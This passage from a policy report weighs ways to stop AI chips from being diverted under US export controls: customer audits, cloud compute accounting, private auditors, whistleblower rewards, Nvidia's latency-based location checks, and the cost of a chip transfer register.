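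Genuine documents can also mislead. The company that allegedly diverted Super Micro's servers had ordered them itself, so someone tracing them only as far as the first delivery could have found every document in order. The fifth step is therefore the most useful for resales, but also the hardest to carry out, because a foreign reseller may refuse to open its files.

### Auditing customer checks and cloud capacity

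Exporters already ask buyers for basic company information. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald would also have them identify the buyer's ultimate owners, executives and sites, and screen the names against US restriction lists. An accredited auditor or a data company would then confirm that the exporter had done this work and had not avoided inconvenient facts. BIS's platform would compare the audit reports with licenses and shipment records. If an exporter shipped 600 GPUs to a customer and filed no report on that customer, the platform would flag the omission.

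Avellar and Grunewald rate both the checks and the audits "medium". Both give meaningful assurance, but a sophisticated buyer can hide behind a complicated corporate structure, and screening software misses owners who aren't in its database. The audits also depend on exporters disclosing that a customer is large enough to need a report. Shipment records can reveal an exporter that fails to disclose this, but a resale within Malaysia creates no US shipment record. A register of transfers would fill that gap if the reseller reported the sale.

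An audit of cloud capacity examines what a data center supplied to each customer. The auditor takes the provider's allocation logs, bills and usage data and calculates:

computing used = peak speed per chip × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

For example, 800 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits "medium" too, because a customer can spread its work across several providers. They suggest that providers share information about large customers, as banks do to detect fraud.

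The proposal predates the November rule, whose threshold depends on hardware speed. An auditor checking compliance with that rule would therefore need to know how many chips the customers had at the same time. A bill for 700,000 H100-hours could mean 324 chips for 90 days, which is below the threshold of about 760 chips, or 972 chips for 30 days, which is above it. The auditor could tell which from the allocation logs, but perhaps not from the bill alone.

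### Private auditors

Accredited private auditors could make more visits than BIS can. Under Grunewald's proposal, a company importing certain chips would have to hire a BIS-approved auditor. BIS could make this a condition of a license, or let importers that hire an auditor skip the license. The auditor would visit data centers at random, count the servers and examine a few closely. It would have to report any sign of diversion to BIS. Candidates include the large accounting firms and inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas.

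Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. That is roughly $3,000 per inspection, which seems enough only for a short visit by someone who lives nearby. At $10,000 per inspection, the cost would still be less than 0.02% of the purchase price.

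The importer would pay the auditor and would remain liable for its own export violations. BIS could penalize an auditor that failed to carry out its approved plan. An auditor that made every planned visit but mistook replica servers for real ones would presumably have met its obligations, so the plan would need to specify how to test the equipment as well as how often to visit.

The biggest weakness is that importers would choose their own auditors. An auditor that reports violations may lose clients to one that finds none, and prosecutors have already accused a Super Micro employee of arranging for a sympathetic auditor. BIS's power to withdraw accreditation would counter this only if BIS could tell which auditors were lenient.

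Some evidence from clothing factories suggests that the choice of auditor matters. *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) compared four ways a global apparel brand obtained auditors for its suppliers. The brand's own auditors recorded more violations. They worked for the buyer, not the factories they inspected, so the closest equivalent for chips would be BIS staff or a manufacturer auditing its distributors. An importer's own compliance department would have a very different incentive, because it would be checking its own employer.

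BIS could assign auditors by lottery and have importers pay them through a common fund, so that no auditor depended on pleasing a client. It could also send its own officers back to some sites unannounced. If a million chips required 840 visits a year, repeating 5% of them would take 42 trips, about a third of what one export control officer handled in a year during the period the inspector general audited.

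Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that three BIS employees could set up the program in two to five months and that six to 14 could run it. This seems feasible even on the current budget, though new hires would need experience that BIS is also looking for in recruits for licensing and enforcement.

### Rewards for insiders

Employees may have handled shipments that their company doesn't show to auditors. Grunewald and Fist want Congress to reward people who report export violations, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for violations of securities law. A successful informant would receive 10% to 30% of the penalty. A Senate bill from April 2025 would fund such a program from penalties and protect employees from retaliation.

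The SEC has paid 444 people more than $2.2 billion, an average of about $5 million each. Grunewald and Fist say the recipients' information helped bring in $7 billion to $22 billion in penalties. Dividing the awards by 30% and by 10% gives that range, so it is an inference from the payment formula and doesn't show how much the SEC would have collected without the program.

Another proposal would let private people sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. The Justice Department could take over a case or let the person who filed it pursue it alone. The False Claims Act already allows such suits for fraud against the government, and they produced about 90% of the $2.2 billion recovered under that law in fiscal 2022.

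Rewards for tips would be well suited to exposing a scheme like the one alleged at Super Micro, where staging thousands of replica servers would have been hard to hide from everyone involved. Foreign employees could claim them too, which matters because most diversion happens abroad. But a share of the penalty is worth little if the violator is a Malaysian shell company with no money left. Tips also arrive unpredictably, so rewards can't replace regular checks. A transfer report would make a tip easier to test, because an employee could point to a specific false entry.

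### Monitoring by the manufacturer

Nvidia has better technical means of checking than BIS or an auditor. Grunewald and Fist estimate its share of the AI chip market at 80% to 95%, so its system could cover most of the chips in a register. Nvidia has developed software that data-center operators can install to monitor their GPUs, and it is working on a feature that estimates the chips' locations from communication delays. Avellar and Grunewald report that this feature is due to appear first on Blackwell chips.

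The software is opt-in, so an operator with something to hide can choose not to install it. BIS could require it as a license condition in the five newly restricted countries, but would then have to decide what happens when a machine stops reporting. Some operators have legitimate reasons to keep their machines off outside networks.

Nvidia also has mixed incentives, because it wants to avoid penalties and wider export bans but earns money from every chip it sells. Grunewald and Fist argue that existing law encourages companies to know as little as possible about later owners. A monitoring system that detected an H100 in Shenzhen would give Nvidia information it could not safely ignore. BIS could rely on such a system only if Nvidia reported missing chips automatically and an outside auditor could test whether it did.

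A delay-based location check, which times a chip's signed answer to a trusted server, could confirm the address in a transfer report without a visit. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds can be at most about 200 kilometers away. That is consistent with a report that the chip is in Johor and rules out Shenzhen. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method "high" and estimate that it would cost under $1 million for firmware plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. They also warn that an adversary could distort the delays or take over a server. A chip must be powered and connected to answer, so the check cannot distinguish between a chip in a box, one in a switched-off server and one that has been shredded. Even when it works, the check would not reveal that a chip had a new owner in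 the same building.

### A rough cost estimate

No one has run a transfer register for AI chips, so any cost estimate depends on assumptions. The estimate below covers a million controlled GPUs outside the United States. It assumes that a fifth of them change owner or site each year in lots of 200, which makes 1,000 transfers, and that the sender and the receiver each spend an hour on each report, at $100 an hour. It also assumes that operators record 10,000 repairs a year, a rate within the range estimated earlier. The number and cost of site visits come from Grunewald, as does the size of the BIS team, taken at the middle of the six-to-14 range.

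| Item | Calculation | Cost per year | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer reports | 2,000 reports × 1 hour × $100 | $200,000 | Chip holders |
| Repair entries | 10,000 entries × 5 minutes, at $100 an hour | $83,000 | Chip holders |
| Document tracing | 100 transfers × 20 hours × $100 | $200,000 | Chip holders |
| Site visits | 840 visits × $3,000 | $2.5 million | Importers |
| BIS staff and database | 10 people × $200,000, plus $500,000 | $2.5 million | US government |
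| Total | | $5.5 million | |

This comes to $5.50 per GPU, or about 0.016% of the $35,000 that an H100 and its share of a server cost in the 2024 Thai order. The figure excludes the initial declaration of existing chips, the location servers and any investigations. If one visit in 20 led to a $50,000 investigation, the total cost would rise by $2.1 million.

The next table raises one assumption at a time to four times its original value.

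| Assumption | Original value | Four times as high | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers a year | 1,000 | 4,000 | $6.7 million |
| Time per transfer report | 60 minutes | 240 minutes | $6.1 million |
| Share of transfers traced | 10% | 40% | $6.1 million |
| Site visits a year | 840 | 3,360 | $13.1 million |
| Cost per visit | $3,000 | $12,000 | $13.1 million |

The total cost depends far more on the number and cost of visits than on the paperwork. If both were four times as high, the total would be about $43 million, still only 0.12% of the hardware's value.

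The number of visits depends mainly on how many sites hold the chips. If sites are equal in size and chosen at random, auditors must average three visits per site every six months to have a 95% chance of visiting a given site at least once in that period. That is six visits per site per year, so a million GPUs spread over 140 sites, with about 7,000 at each, would require 840 visits a year. The same GPUs spread over 560 sites would require 3,360 visits a year.

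Visiting sites in proportion to their size keeps the cost down but leaves small holders almost unchecked. With 420 visits every six months, a site with 100 of the million GPUs would have about a 4% chance of a visit. Auditors would have to set aside some visits for small resellers and recent buyers, and decide which of them to visit using tips, failed location checks and mismatched reports.

BIS's share of the estimated cost is about 1% of its fiscal 2026 budget. If BIS made the 840 visits itself, it would need about six more officers at the pace of about 136 checks per officer per year. That would be a large addition to the 11 officers it had during the period the inspector general audited.
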